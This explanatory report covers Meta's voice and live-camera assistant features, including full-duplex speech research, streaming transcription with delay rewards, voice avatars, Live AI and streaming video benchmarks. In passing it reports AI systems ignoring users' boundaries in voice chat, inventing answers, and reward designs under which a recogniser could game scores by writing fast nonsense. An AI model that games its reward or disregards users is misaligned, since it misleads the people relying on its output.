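X_p is the probability that a language model assigns to the right reasoning and answer after p words, N is the number of words in the question, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The value of ζ is 0 before the question starts and 1 at its end. In the training examples, the reasoning began once ζ reached 0.95.

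The model often failed to revise its early reasoning when the rest of the question changed things. Further training that rewarded correct and shorter reasoning cut latency by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. This was a research result on Moshi, and Meta has not said that its assistant works this way.

### Talking while a map loads

Images and maps add a longer delay because they come from tools outside the language model. An assistant can hide much of that delay by speaking while the tool runs. For a map, the model produces a request and a sentence to say aloud. The app sends the request and immediately starts playing the sentence. When the map arrives, the app displays it and adds the result to the conversation so the model can talk about it.

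*Stream RAG* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, found that using tools for such lookups added 3.37 seconds in its experiments. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words per minute, the assistant could fill that time with a sentence of about nine words, as long as the sentence doesn't contain anything the lookup has yet to find. For example, the assistant can say "Let me see what's near you this afternoon", but it can't name the nearest café until the lookup finishes. Talking while a picture is generated is easier, since the assistant usually doesn't need to know exactly how the picture turned out.

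Arora and colleagues also tested saving time by starting the search before the user stops speaking. In one version, the system sends a new query at fixed intervals, then uses the earliest query whose results match those for the complete question. This needs no extra training, but it runs many searches in parallel. In the other version, the model learns when a new query is worthwhile, and each new query cancels the one before.

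The trained version was tested on questions that people had recorded. With no tools, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 13.1% correctly and began its response after 1.24 seconds. Ordinary tool use raised accuracy to 26.9% but lengthened the wait to 5.40 seconds. With early searching, accuracy was 37.4% and the wait was 3.60 seconds. The extra accuracy probably comes more from the additional training than from the timing. A silence of 3.60 seconds is still long, so an assistant would need to say something in the meantime.

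Early searches can also go wrong. When asked "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?", the model sometimes first searched for the founder of Red Bull and then failed to correct itself. The researchers added wrong early queries to the training data, and the model learned to recover from them.

Full-duplex models need a way to send a request without reading it aloud. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes a model with a separate writing channel that stays active while it listens and while it speaks. Such a channel could carry a request for a map.

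### Meta's voice work before May 2026

Meta had worked on simultaneous speech for at least four years. *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov et al., 2022) introduced dGSLM, a model trained without text on 2,000 hours of recorded conversation, with each speaker on a separate channel. It generated both sides of a dialogue, including laughter, and its turn-taking was more natural than that of a chain of separate models. Because it produced both speakers, it demonstrated conversational timing but was not yet an assistant.

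Two years later, Veluri, Peloquin and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington introduced SyncLLM in *Beyond Turn-Based Interfaces* (2024). They built it on a Llama 3 text model, which gave its speech more content. They had two versions of the model, trained on different data, talk to each other with simulated internet delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Delay complicates full-duplex conversation because the sound the model receives is always slightly out of date.

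Meta released the technology in April 2025 as an optional demo in the Meta AI app in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta said the demo generated speech directly instead of reading out written responses. SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces standalone AI app for personalized assistance* (2025) compared it to a phone call because the assistant listened while speaking. The assistant also added pauses and filler words to sound natural.

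The demo was also much less useful than the ordinary voice mode. It had no access to the web or real-time information. A Meta help page warned that its answers might be inaccurate and that it might not be able to generate images or use saved details about the user. Meta advertised similar abilities for voice in May 2026.

Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* that Meta bought PlayAI, a voice-cloning company, in July 2025 and that PlayAI's 35 employees joined Meta. Meta confirmed the purchase. Huang, citing a person with direct knowledge, reported in *Meta Acquires AI Audio Startup WaveForms* that Meta acquired WaveForms AI in August 2025. WaveForms co-founder Alexis Conneau had worked on GPT-4's voice mode at OpenAI.

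SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly acquires voice AI startup WaveForms* (2025) reports that WaveForms was training a single model to replace a chain of three programs, and planned to have it detect emotion in speech. Meta reportedly told staff in a memo that PlayAI would help improve the assistant's voice features. The two companies gave Meta expertise in both the single-model and chained designs.

### Which design the May feature used

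Meta has not said how the feature produces speech, but *Life After Llama* lists text as Muse Spark's only output, which suggests a separate synthesiser. The feature's access to images, maps and Reels is also consistent with a design built around a text model, since Meta says Muse Spark can use tools and the 2025 full-duplex demo lacked most of those abilities.

The ability to interrupt doesn't rule out a chain, because a chain can allow that too. Text output is also compatible with full duplex. *An LLM Is All You Need* describes a system that makes conversation full duplex by training other parts around an existing multimodal model, which stays unchanged and can only take turns. Meta could have done something similar with Muse Spark. Its later Muse Realtime Voice doesn't show how the May feature works, since it arrived in November in a different product, the Muse agent app, as Gangwar (2026)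 reported in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*.

In the May release, Muse Spark therefore most likely wrote the answer and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. It is less clear whether Muse Spark received the user's audio or a transcript from a separate speech recogniser. This matters to users because a transcript leaves out their tone of voice.

### How voice chat affects its users

A more natural voice might make people grow attached to an assistant or spend more time with it. The main controlled evidence concerns ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. It also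 assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups.

The voice groups used the chatbot for longer, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, compared with 4.35 for the text group. After adjusting for time spent, both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group at the end, with regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5) and showed a little less compulsive or excessive use.

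These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot more. With longer daily use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. Across all the groups, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the required minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

The favourable result is also harder to interpret because it adjusts for time spent with the chatbot. Voice seems to have led people to use it for longer, and comparing people who spent equal time leaves out any harm or benefit from those extra minutes. Participants averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, so the findings about heavy use depend on a fairly small number of people.

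Conversations were more emotional in text than in voice, and people disclosed more about themselves when typing, perhaps because others can't overhear it. An automated classifier judged that 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest that voice users may have been cut off before they could put their thoughts into words. If so, poor endpointing can make an assistant seem inconsiderate as well as clumsy.

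The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one is better or worse than not. Four weeks may also be too short for some effects to appear. The instructions that made one voice more engaging changed both what it said and how it sounded.

Fang and colleagues studied a different model from Meta AI's, with different safeguards. Each participant had to use either voice or text throughout, while people using Meta's app can switch between them and may have Reels on the screen while they talk. The finding most likely to apply to Meta's app is that people spend longer with a chatbot when they can speak to it, but this is a guess until someone measures it there.

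## The speech models Meta described later

Meta explained more about its speech technology in the autumn than it had in May. On 1 September 2026 it released Muse Voice Transcribe, which turns speech into text. On 5 November it began giving users in the United States Muse Realtime Voice, which produces speech, and Muse Realtime Avatar, which animates a character to accompany the speech. Meta does not appear to have connected any of these models with Voice Conversations. Early versions may have been running in May, but the published designs don't show how that feature worked.

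### How Muse Voice Transcribe works

Muse Voice Transcribe writes while the person is still talking, so it has to commit to words before it has heard the rest, unlike a program that transcribes a finished recording and can use the end of a sentence to make sense of the beginning. It takes in sound in pieces of 80 milliseconds, and after each piece it either waits for more or writes a token. It can handle recordings of more than an hour, according to *Meta甩出语音转写“神器”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 智东西.

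If someone says "Message Ann", the model can write "Message" almost at once, because few other words fit the sound. When "An" arrives, the name could still be Ann, Anna or Andrew, so it makes sense to wait. If the next three pieces of audio contain only silence, the model can write "Ann", 240 milliseconds later than if it had guessed right away.

Moshi, the full-duplex model that Shih and colleagues used, has steps of the same length but produces speech. Muse Voice Transcribe outputs only text, so a spoken assistant built on it would still need a language model and a speech synthesiser.

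Besides transcribing speech, the model works out who is speaking (diarisation) and when each person has finished. Van Weelie (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* that most voice products use a separate system for each of these jobs, and that every hand-off adds delay and another possible point of failure. Meta's model does all three in one pass, putting speaker labels and end-of-turn marks in the same output stream as the words. A short exchange might come out as a label for the first speaker, "Are you free on Friday", an end-of-turn mark, a label for the second speaker, and "After six".

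Putting everything in one stream lets the model use the words as well as the silence to judge whether a turn has ended. The words can also help with speaker labels, since a question followed by an answer often means someone else has started talking. The model can label more than 20 speakers in one recording.

LiveKit, which provides software for building voice agents, tells developers who connect to Meta's recogniser to keep sending audio even during silence. This fits the step-by-step design, because if the audio stopped when the user stopped talking, the model would have no further steps in which to write the last word or mark the end of the turn.

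LiveKit's connection to the model doesn't support diarisation, so an app built with it gets a transcript without speaker labels. An app can give the model a list of expected keywords, which makes it more likely to recognise unusual names or technical terms, but LiveKit's connection can't change that list during a stream. A meeting app using LiveKit would therefore need to supply the participants' names before anyone began to speak.

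Meta trained the model on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 by launch. It can follow a speaker who changes language between or within sentences, which would address the chained design's trouble with code-switching. Developers can still tell the model which language to expect.

### Learning when to wait

A speech recogniser can transcribe more accurately if it waits longer, but the transcript then arrives later. Many streaming recognisers use one fixed delay for every word, which has to be long enough for the difficult ones. Muse Voice Transcribe varies the delay from word to word, a method Meta calls adaptive delay. 9to5Mac described the model as moving quickly through easier speech.

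If nine out of ten words in a sentence need a delay of 160 milliseconds and the tenth needs 800, a recogniser with a fixed delay has to hold back every word for 800 milliseconds to get them all right. One that adapts the delay perfectly to each word would average 224 milliseconds (0.9 × 160 + 0.1 × 800). A real model will save somewhat less, because it will sometimes misjudge which words are difficult.

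Meta used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to wait, according to the company's statement in Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages*. Ordinary training is poorly suited to this because it relies on results changing smoothly as the model's weights change. Waiting and writing are separate choices, so a tiny change to the weights may leave the timing of every word unchanged or move a word by a whole step. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026), a paper on a similar recogniser, gets around this by having the model transcribe the same recording several times, scoring each attempt, and training the model to favour the better ones.

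Meta's score multiplies a reward for accuracy by a reward for low delay. In simplified form:

R = A × D

A is higher when the transcript has fewer wrong words, and D is higher when the words appear sooner. Adding the two rewards instead can teach the model something quite different. One example, with invented numbers, is a sentence spoken in a noisy street, where even a model that waits longer gets only some of the words right.

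| What the model does | Accuracy reward | Delay reward | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses immediately | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Waits, then writes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

With addition, the immediate guess scores higher even though nearly all of it is wrong, so training would push the model towards writing nonsense quickly whenever the sound was poor. With multiplication, waiting scores more than twice as much as guessing.

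The two methods also reward speed differently. When the rewards are added, raising the delay reward by 0.1 always raises the total by 0.1. When they are multiplied, the model gains little from being fast if its transcript is inaccurate, because the same increase raises the total by 0.1 × A, where A is the accuracy reward. The gain is 0.09 when A is 0.9, but only 0.01 when A is 0.1.

*Look Less, Hear Better* addresses another way a bad transcript can look fast. The paper's delay measure counts only the words the model got right, so a model that wrote two easy words correctly and left out the rest would have an excellent average delay. The researchers therefore made credit for speed depend on the quality of the transcript.

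Plain multiplication has a drawback of its own, which is that a perfect transcript earns almost nothing if its delay reward is close to zero. *Low-Latency LLM-Based Streaming Multi-Talker ASR with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) multiplies the accuracy reward by a gentler factor:

M = (1 + λF) / (1 + λ)

F is the credit for speed, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much speed matters. If λ is 0.25, the slowest possible transcript keeps 80% of its accuracy reward. If the delay rewards are used as F in the noisy-street example, the patient transcript would score 0.53 and the guess 0.10. This version treats speed as a secondary goal, which suits meeting notes better than a conversation, where someone is waiting for a reply.

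Researchers outside Meta were also working on variable delays. *X2Streaming-ASR* (2026) describes a recogniser for Chinese and English that learns when to commit to each character, using a reward based on both mistakes and delay. It also explains that early mistakes can cause problems because some systems start other services from an unfinished transcript. A wrong word can misdirect those services, and a late one delays them.

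### Accuracy, delay and price

Muse Voice Transcribe ranked first on Artificial Analysis's test of streaming recognisers on 1 September. Its word error rate was 3.1%, or about three wrong, missing or added words for every hundred spoken. Van Weelie compares it with products from the specialist speech companies Cartesia and ElevenLabs. A dash means the comparison has no figure.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Delay after speech ends | Price per 1,000 minutes |
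|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 s | $3 |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 3.4% | 0.43 s | $4 |
| ElevenLabs | – | 0.14 s | – |

Artificial Analysis measured the error rates, and the delays probably come from the same test. The prices are what the companies charge developers, which works out to 18 cents an hour for Meta and 24 cents for Cartesia.

Few people would notice the difference in accuracy. If mistakes were random, a 12-word request would contain at least one about 31% of the time with Meta's model (1 − 0.969¹²) and 34% of the time with Cartesia's. In practice, mistakes cluster around names and noisy passages, so fewer requests would contain one. The language model can also often recover the intended meaning, though not when the mistake is in a name or number.

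The delay matters more for conversation. Meta's model finished 0.27 seconds before Cartesia's, a difference longer than the average gap between speakers in the ten-language study of turn-taking. ElevenLabs' model was only 0.02 seconds faster than Meta's.

Meta's figure of 0.16 seconds, or 160 milliseconds, equals two of the model's steps. In the invented figures for a well-tuned chain, deciding that the user had finished and completing the transcript took a combined 300 milliseconds. If Muse Voice Transcribe did both in 160, the total wait would fall from 700 milliseconds to 560. That may be optimistic, because the last word and the end-of-turn mark may not arrive together. The model might write "Friday" promptly but wait before marking the end of the turn, in case the speaker adds a time.

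Van Weelie reports a speaker-labelling error of 17.5% for Meta's model, compared with 21.1% to 28.6% for its rivals. These figures come from public diarisation benchmarks, not Artificial Analysis's streaming test, and Meta seems to have run the comparison itself. Diarisation error is usually the time a system spends missing speech, detecting speech that isn't there or naming the wrong speaker, as a share of total speaking time. By that measure, 17.5% means ten and a half minutes of errors per hour of speech. Meta's lead over its rivals is clearer here than on word errors, though its model also has clearer room for improvement.

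Meta's first place on the streaming test may not have lasted. The ranking was three months old by December, and a competitor's new model could have changed it. Outsiders can keep testing the model through Meta's API, but they can't run it themselves because Meta did not release the weights.

### One stream for the voice and the face

Meta built Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar for Muse, the agent app it had launched on 8 September. Muse looks like a text-message conversation, but each user's agent has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, where it can continue long tasks, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). At launch, people typed to it. Meta previewed the voice and the avatars later that month at Connect, its annual developer event, Europa Press' *Meta potencia su IA Muse con voz en tiempo real* (2026) reported. Zuckerberg talked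 on stage with his own Muse, a figure called Agrippa in a white robe and laurel wreath.

Muse Realtime Voice produces one stream of tokens that carries both what the character says and how it says it. Part of the system turns those tokens into sound, and Muse Realtime Avatar uses the same tokens to generate lip movements, facial expressions and gestures. In a chained system, the synthesiser has to infer the tone of a reply from its text, and a program that then animated a face would have to infer its movements from the sound.

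智东西's *能和Muse打视频电话了* (2026) takes this explanation from a technical post that Meta published around the time of Connect. Using one source for both the voice and the avatar should keep them in sync. If the voice rises in surprise, the avatar model gets the information about that rise at the same time as the sound generator, so it doesn't have to wait to analyse the finished audio. The system still has to draw the images fast enough to keep up.

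Meta says it can send portrait video at 25 frames a second and a resolution of 448 by 768 pixels, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026). That allows 40 milliseconds for each frame. The frame rate is close to cinema film's, but each frame has only about a sixth as many pixels as full high definition. This is probably enough for a cartoon character on a phone.

The same report puts the delay between the end of the user's speech and the first sound and picture at about 870 milliseconds. Meta measured this itself, and no independent test appears to exist. The delay is a little over four times the 208-millisecond average for people answering yes-or-no questions. It is also longer than the 700 milliseconds in the example of a well-tuned chain, although that chain generates no video. The figure covers sound and picture together, and voice-only calls may be faster.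 The figure also doesn't show how much the delay varies, and an occasional three-second pause would bother people more than a steady delay of just under one second.

The avatar may make the delay easier to tolerate. It reacts while it listens and speaks, according to Meta's announcement in WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice*. On an ordinary voice call, a silence of nearly a second could mean that the assistant hasn't heard, but a face that looks attentive suggests that an answer is coming.

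Users start a call by tapping a phone icon. They can use voice alone, keep the avatar beside the chat or fill the screen with it. The default character is a cartoon called Jolly, but users can replace it with a person, an animal or something else, and choose from hundreds of voices, including a pirate. Meta puts an invisible watermark in the generated video to make its origin traceable. This could help if someone passes off a recording of a lifelike avatar as a real person, as long as the recipient can check for the mark.

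Muse can also work on a task in the background during a call. In one of Meta's demonstrations, it plays a hiring manager in a practice interview, and the user asks it to email the recruiter afterwards to confirm a date. This poses the same problem as talking while a map loads, but on a larger scale.

### What early users reported

The best early evidence of how the calls feel comes from posts on X that *能和Muse打视频电话了* collected the day after the American launch. People enjoyed the characters and thought the face and voice matched well. One user interrupted to ask which button turned the voice feature on, and thought the exchange still felt natural. Another praised how Muse handled background noise.

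A heavier user was less satisfied. This person had talked to Muse every day since getting the feature, sometimes for more than an hour at a time. Muse often repeated itself after an interruption and sometimes started talking before the user had finished a sentence.

Other voice systems have shown both faults. Muse may have misjudged a pause, lost track of what the user had already heard, or gone back to its old answer after the interruption. Meta's response time does not measure any of these problems. A system that starts speaking sooner after every pause will have a shorter response time but will interrupt people more often.

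A handful of posts can't show how common these faults are, because people tend to post when something delights or annoys them, and the news site chose which posts to include. Still, the complaint deserves some weight because it comes from long conversations, which give an assistant more chances to lose track than a demonstration lasting a minute or two.

### Who can call Muse, and calls that Muse makes

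Gangwar reported that the voice feature covers the Muse app on phones, the web and Mac computers, but was available only in the United States at launch. The web version had taken longer to prepare, and in late September Shabanov (2026) reported in *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* that Meta was still working on calls in the browser. Canadians could not use the feature because Muse was not yet in Canada's App Store, according to Blake (2026) in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet*.

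On 12 November Meta began letting paying subscribers in the United States ask Muse to phone businesses for them. According to Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, it can make a reservation, schedule an appointment or wait on hold. Subscriptions start at $20 a month, and Meta had been testing the feature with a limited group since September, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*. Google's Pixel phones already had a similar feature.

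These calls are harder in some ways than a conversation with the app's user. The person who answers at a restaurant hasn't chosen to talk to an AI, may be in a noisy room, and will probably hang up if it keeps interrupting. It is unclear from Meta's announcement of the feature whether Muse Realtime Voice does the speaking, so the 870-millisecond figure may not apply to these calls.

The public figures for Muse's popularity date from before either feature reached the general public. The Information reported that more than 500,000 people used Muse in its first week. A day later, Zuckerberg said that "millions" had tried it. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) gives both figures and contrasts them with the 100 million people who joined Threads in its first five days. Both figures for Muse could be right, since Zuckerberg was speaking about two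 weeks after the launch and "tried" could include people who opened the app once. Neither figure counts downloads or measures how many people talk to Muse aloud.

### What happened to voice in the Meta AI app

By September, Muse Voice Transcribe handled dictation in Meta AI for Mac and in Muse Code, Meta's coding product. Mac users can dictate into any application, not just the assistant. This only replaces typing, however, and Meta did not list Voice Conversations on phones among the model's uses.

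In the November announcement, Meta described the new conversational voice as a feature of the Muse app and did not offer it in the Meta AI app. Meta plans to extend spoken conversations with Muse to its glasses and to the Muse Charm, a small wearable device with a screen. At Connect, Zuckerberg called Muse "the centerpiece" of the company's vision, and in October he told investors that he hoped the glasses would bring in more Muse users and subscription revenue. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to put its best voice technology in Muse first.

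Meta does not seem to have withdrawn Voice Conversations or announced a replacement. The feature remains useful to people who can't get Muse, a group that in November included everyone in Canada. American users now have two Meta apps they can talk to, and Meta has explained the newer one's voice system in more detail.

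## Live AI on the phone: asking about what the camera shows

Meta announced Live AI for the phone in May, giving a landmark and a household task as examples, but did not explain how to start a session or what appears on the screen. The closest guide is Meta's help page for the earlier glasses version, *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, so the phone app may differ in some of the details below.

### A session, and how it differs from sending a photo

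Someone wearing the glasses says "Hey Meta, start live AI" and can then ask a series of questions without repeating "Hey Meta". On a phone, the user would presumably open the camera inside the Meta AI app and start talking. If they point it at a cathedral and ask what it is, the app sends images and the question to Meta's servers, Muse Spark writes an answer, and the app plays it as speech. They might then walk to a clock tower and ask whether it is as old as the last building, which is similar to a question Meta lists for the glasses. To answer, the model has to identify both the tower and the building that came before it.

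A leaking pipe under a sink would take more back-and-forth. The user asks where the water is coming from, the assistant asks for a closer view of the joint, and the user moves the phone and keeps talking. The user can interrupt the assistant by saying "Stop" or asking something else. On the glasses, pausing a session turns off the camera and microphone. When the wearer resumes, the assistant can still refer to the earlier conversation.

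Before Live AI, the glasses had Look and Ask, which took one snapshot per question, much like sending a photo in the Meta AI app. nextpit's *Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Just Got Smarter with Live AI, Translation, and More* noted that the wearer had to summon the assistant again for every question. TechRadar's *Best Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses update yet adds Live AI tools* (2024) described Live AI as a video version of Look and Ask.

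A single photo is still better for some tasks, such as reading the serial number on a boiler, because the user can pick the moment, retake a blurred picture and wait for a slower, more careful answer. Live video helps more when the scene is changing or the user doesn't yet know what to point at.

### From video to tokens

Phones usually record about 30 frames a second, far more than a language model can use, so live assistants work from a sample. Gemini takes one frame a second by default, according to *PhoStream* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone assistants. *PhoStream* samples its own videos at two frames a second to miss fewer fast actions. One frame a second is enough to show that a traffic light has changed, but keys dropped from waist height land in less than half a second, so the whole fall could happen between two frames.

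The assistant then converts each frame into tokens, as it does with a photo. *I Can See Forever!* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a visual encoder processes the frame and a projection layer converts the result into a form the language model can use.

Meta has not said how many frames Live AI samples or how many tokens each one takes up. Google has published such figures for Gemini. Its developer documentation for earlier Gemini models gives 258 tokens per video frame at standard resolution, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. As an illustration, a ten-minute session at one frame a second would produce:

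- Images: 600 × 258 = 154,800 tokens
- Sound: 600 × 32 = 19,200 tokens
- Total: 174,000 tokens

That is about two-thirds of the 262,000 tokens that the April version of Muse Spark could process at once, and at the same rate a conversation would reach the limit after about 15 minutes. Live AI may use quite different numbers. Google's low-resolution setting uses only 66 tokens per frame, which reduces the image total to 39,600 tokens but makes small print harder to read.

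In long sessions, the system therefore has to choose what to keep. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the model has the last 60 seconds of video and the full text of the conversation. If a user puts down a pair of scissors in the second minute and asks in the fifth where they are, the model no longer has the video of them and can answer only if someone mentioned them aloud. Other systems compress old frames or save a selection, but they have to choose what to keep before they know what the user will ask.

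Questions like "What's this?" cause a separate problem because they don't name the object. The model has to identify it from the picture, perhaps because it is in the centre, in the user's hand or being pointed at. If the user is turning while they speak, the object may have left the picture by the end of the question, so the model needs the frame from the moment they said "this".

Glasses could also track the wearer's eyes. In *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026), 23 people picked out physical objects by gaze and voice. The eye tracking had an average calibration error of 1.16 degrees, or about four centimetres at a distance of two metres, which is accurate enough for a mug on a table but not for one button among several. A phone user has to aim the camera instead, or say "the red one on the left".

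### Live AI on the glasses since 2024

Meta announced Live AI at its Connect event in 2024 and released it that December to Ray-Ban Meta glasses owners in an early-access programme. PetaPixel's *Meta Adds Real Time AI Video to Its Smart Glasses* (2024) reported that it was limited to the United States and Canada. Meta (2024) said the assistant would eventually offer useful suggestions before the wearer asked. It also warned that the test features "may not always get it right".

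The wider release was gradual. In July 2025, a user on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision people, quoted the conditions in *Ray-banMeta glasses and live AI?* (2025): the feature was English only, still rolling out in the two countries, and unavailable in Texas and Illinois. By September it was available on all of Meta's AI glasses in the United States and Canada, according to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025). The article's writer had tried the feature and found that it worked as described.

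A live demonstration of Live AI failed at Connect on 17 September 2025. Jack Mancuso, a chef with a large online following, was wearing the glasses in a kitchen on Meta's campus. The assistant complimented him on his soy sauce and other ingredients. When he asked what to do first to make a Korean-inspired steak sauce, it told him that he had already combined the base ingredients, which he had not. He asked again and got the same reply. Fortune (2025) reported that Mancuso then handed back to Zuckerberg and that both blamed the Wi-Fi.

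Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation on Instagram. The venue's loudspeakers had broadcast Mancuso's command, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had sent the Live AI traffic to a development server to keep the demonstration separate from other users, and all those sessions overloaded it. Rehearsals had involved fewer devices. Futurism quoted Bosworth as saying "we DDoS'd ourselves, basically", a reference to attacks that bring down a server by flooding it with traffic. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* (2025) reported that he considered it a failure of the demonstration, not the product.

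An overloaded server would explain a slow answer or no answer better than a fluent wrong one. UploadVR suggested that the server might have replayed saved replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta might have partly faked the demonstration. The model may instead have seen bottles and bowls and assumed that the cooking had begun. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) records ChatGPT making similar assumptions with no sign of an overloaded server.

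One failure under such odd conditions is little evidence of how often Live AI fails in an ordinary kitchen. An accidental start is also less likely on a phone if users have to open the camera by hand. UploadVR pointed out that Meta AI, unlike its main rivals, could not check whose voice had given a command.

### What changes on a phone

A phone's screen shows what the camera is capturing, so a sighted user can see if half of a label is outside the picture before asking about it. The screen could also display the answer as text, which is easier to check than speech, but neither the preview nor the text helps a user who can't see the screen.

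A phone camera has to be held, which is awkward for someone using a spanner under a sink or stirring a sauce. A camera on glasses leaves the hands free and points wherever the wearer's head does, but a phone can reach behind a washing machine.

Aiming a camera is much harder for people who can't see the picture. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 761 videos totalling 46.9 hours, with 94% of the footage coming from visually impaired people. Their recordings were often obstructed, too dark, too bright, rotated or upside down. *VIABench* therefore tests whether a model detects that the picture has become unusable and tells the user to move the camera. Live AI could be weak at this, since Muse Spark often invented answers about a missing chart in Meta's own tests.

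A phone has a much larger battery than a pair of glasses, but a live session keeps the camera, microphone, screen and data connection running at the same time. Meta did not say in May how much battery a session uses. Running out of battery is also a bigger problem on a phone than on glasses for someone who needs the phone for maps and calls.

Some people have worn a phone around the neck to try to get the benefits of glasses. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues complained about the weight, and clothes rubbing against the phone made it harder for the system to hear them. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), a study with blind and low-vision people, nine of 15 participants welcomed hands-free devices but cared more about how capable the AI was, so a phone with a good assistant would be more useful to them than glasses with a poor one.

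### Tests with questions during a video

Ordinary video tests let a model examine a whole recording before it answers. Streaming tests are closer to Live AI because the model can use only what has happened so far. StreamingBench, one of the best known, has 900 videos with questions at five points in each, according to *OASIS* (2026). On the benchmark's questions about what is visible in real time, people scored 91.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 75.7% and GPT-4o 73.3%, according to *What Should a Streaming Video Model Remember?* (2026). Gemini did much worse on counting questions, getting 48.7% right compared with 91.3% for people.

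Those commercial models date from 2024, and later research systems did better. *Supervising the Visible State* (2026) reports that a version of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.5% using only four frames, while the ordinary version scored 70.2% using many more. The four-frame version scored only 42.0% on counting.

Lu and colleagues built their test around phones. It has 5,572 questions about 578 videos, which average 13.3 minutes and include vlogs, app tutorials and footage from blind people. The model receives new video every second and has to answer in its own words. Some questions are about the present, some are about the past, and the rest are about something that hasn't happened yet, such as "Tell me when they finish organizing the closet, how does the group celebrate?" For those, the model should stay silent until the event happens and then answer within two seconds.

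| Model | Present | Past | Future | Future questions answered too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.8 | 82.2 | 16.4 | 79.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 80.5 | 77.3 | 33.4 | 56.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 71.3 | 62.9 | 44.3 | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.2 | 77.2 | 1.3 | 97.9% |

The first three columns of figures are scores out of 100. Doubao is made by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Qwen by Alibaba. In the closet example, Gemini immediately answered that the group high-fived one another. Doubao-Seed-1.6 waited eight seconds and correctly reported that they raised their arms and cheered. The newer Doubao model was better than the older one at questions about the present and past but worse at waiting. Sound raised Gemini's score on past events from 72.8 to 82.2 but made it slightly more likely to answer questions about future events too early.

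Another language model graded the answers, though people who graded a sample of 200 videos found the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the first draft of the questions, which may have given it an advantage on those about the present and past. That possible advantage makes the low score on future events more convincing.

When the camera shows a landmark or a room, the model also has to know where things are. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,680 questions about space, based on 348 videos. Some need only the current view, such as how far away an object is. Others require the model to remember something out of sight, plan a route or build a map of everywhere the camera has been. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the 38 systems, 59.2, where guessing would score 31.3. People scored 92.2 when they could search back through the video and 86.6 when they had to watch it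 once and rely on memory.

Maps were the weakest area for 32 of the 38 systems. Gemini did no better than guessing when it had to match the camera's path to a view from above. Part of the difficulty may come from the sampling, since most of the systems received 128 frames spread evenly over the video so far. At the average length of 8.8 minutes, that is about one frame every four seconds.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the models' scores by an average of 3.9 points on questions that required connecting frames from different times, but lowered them by 1.0 point on questions about the current view. If Meta lets Live AI users choose between Instant and Thinking, the slower Thinking mode might therefore answer simple questions about the present slightly less accurately. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a Meta system, and newer models may well score higher.

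### What blind and low-vision people found

Blind and low-vision people have more reason than most to use a live camera assistant, but fewer ways to notice its mistakes. Chang and colleagues asked six blind and two low-vision people, aged from 18 to over 70, to use ChatGPT's live video on a phone. In two-hour sessions, the participants worked through tasks such as telling spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room and locating a lift. The researchers wanted to identify the kinds of problems that came up and did not calculate a success rate.

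ChatGPT did well when the object was still and clearly in view. It correctly picked the one of three chocolate bars with the most cocoa, and told a participant to tilt another bar away from the light so it could read the label. One woman with some sight in her left eye couldn't see the glass doors of a building. ChatGPT told her to head for a bright area, and she found the entrance.

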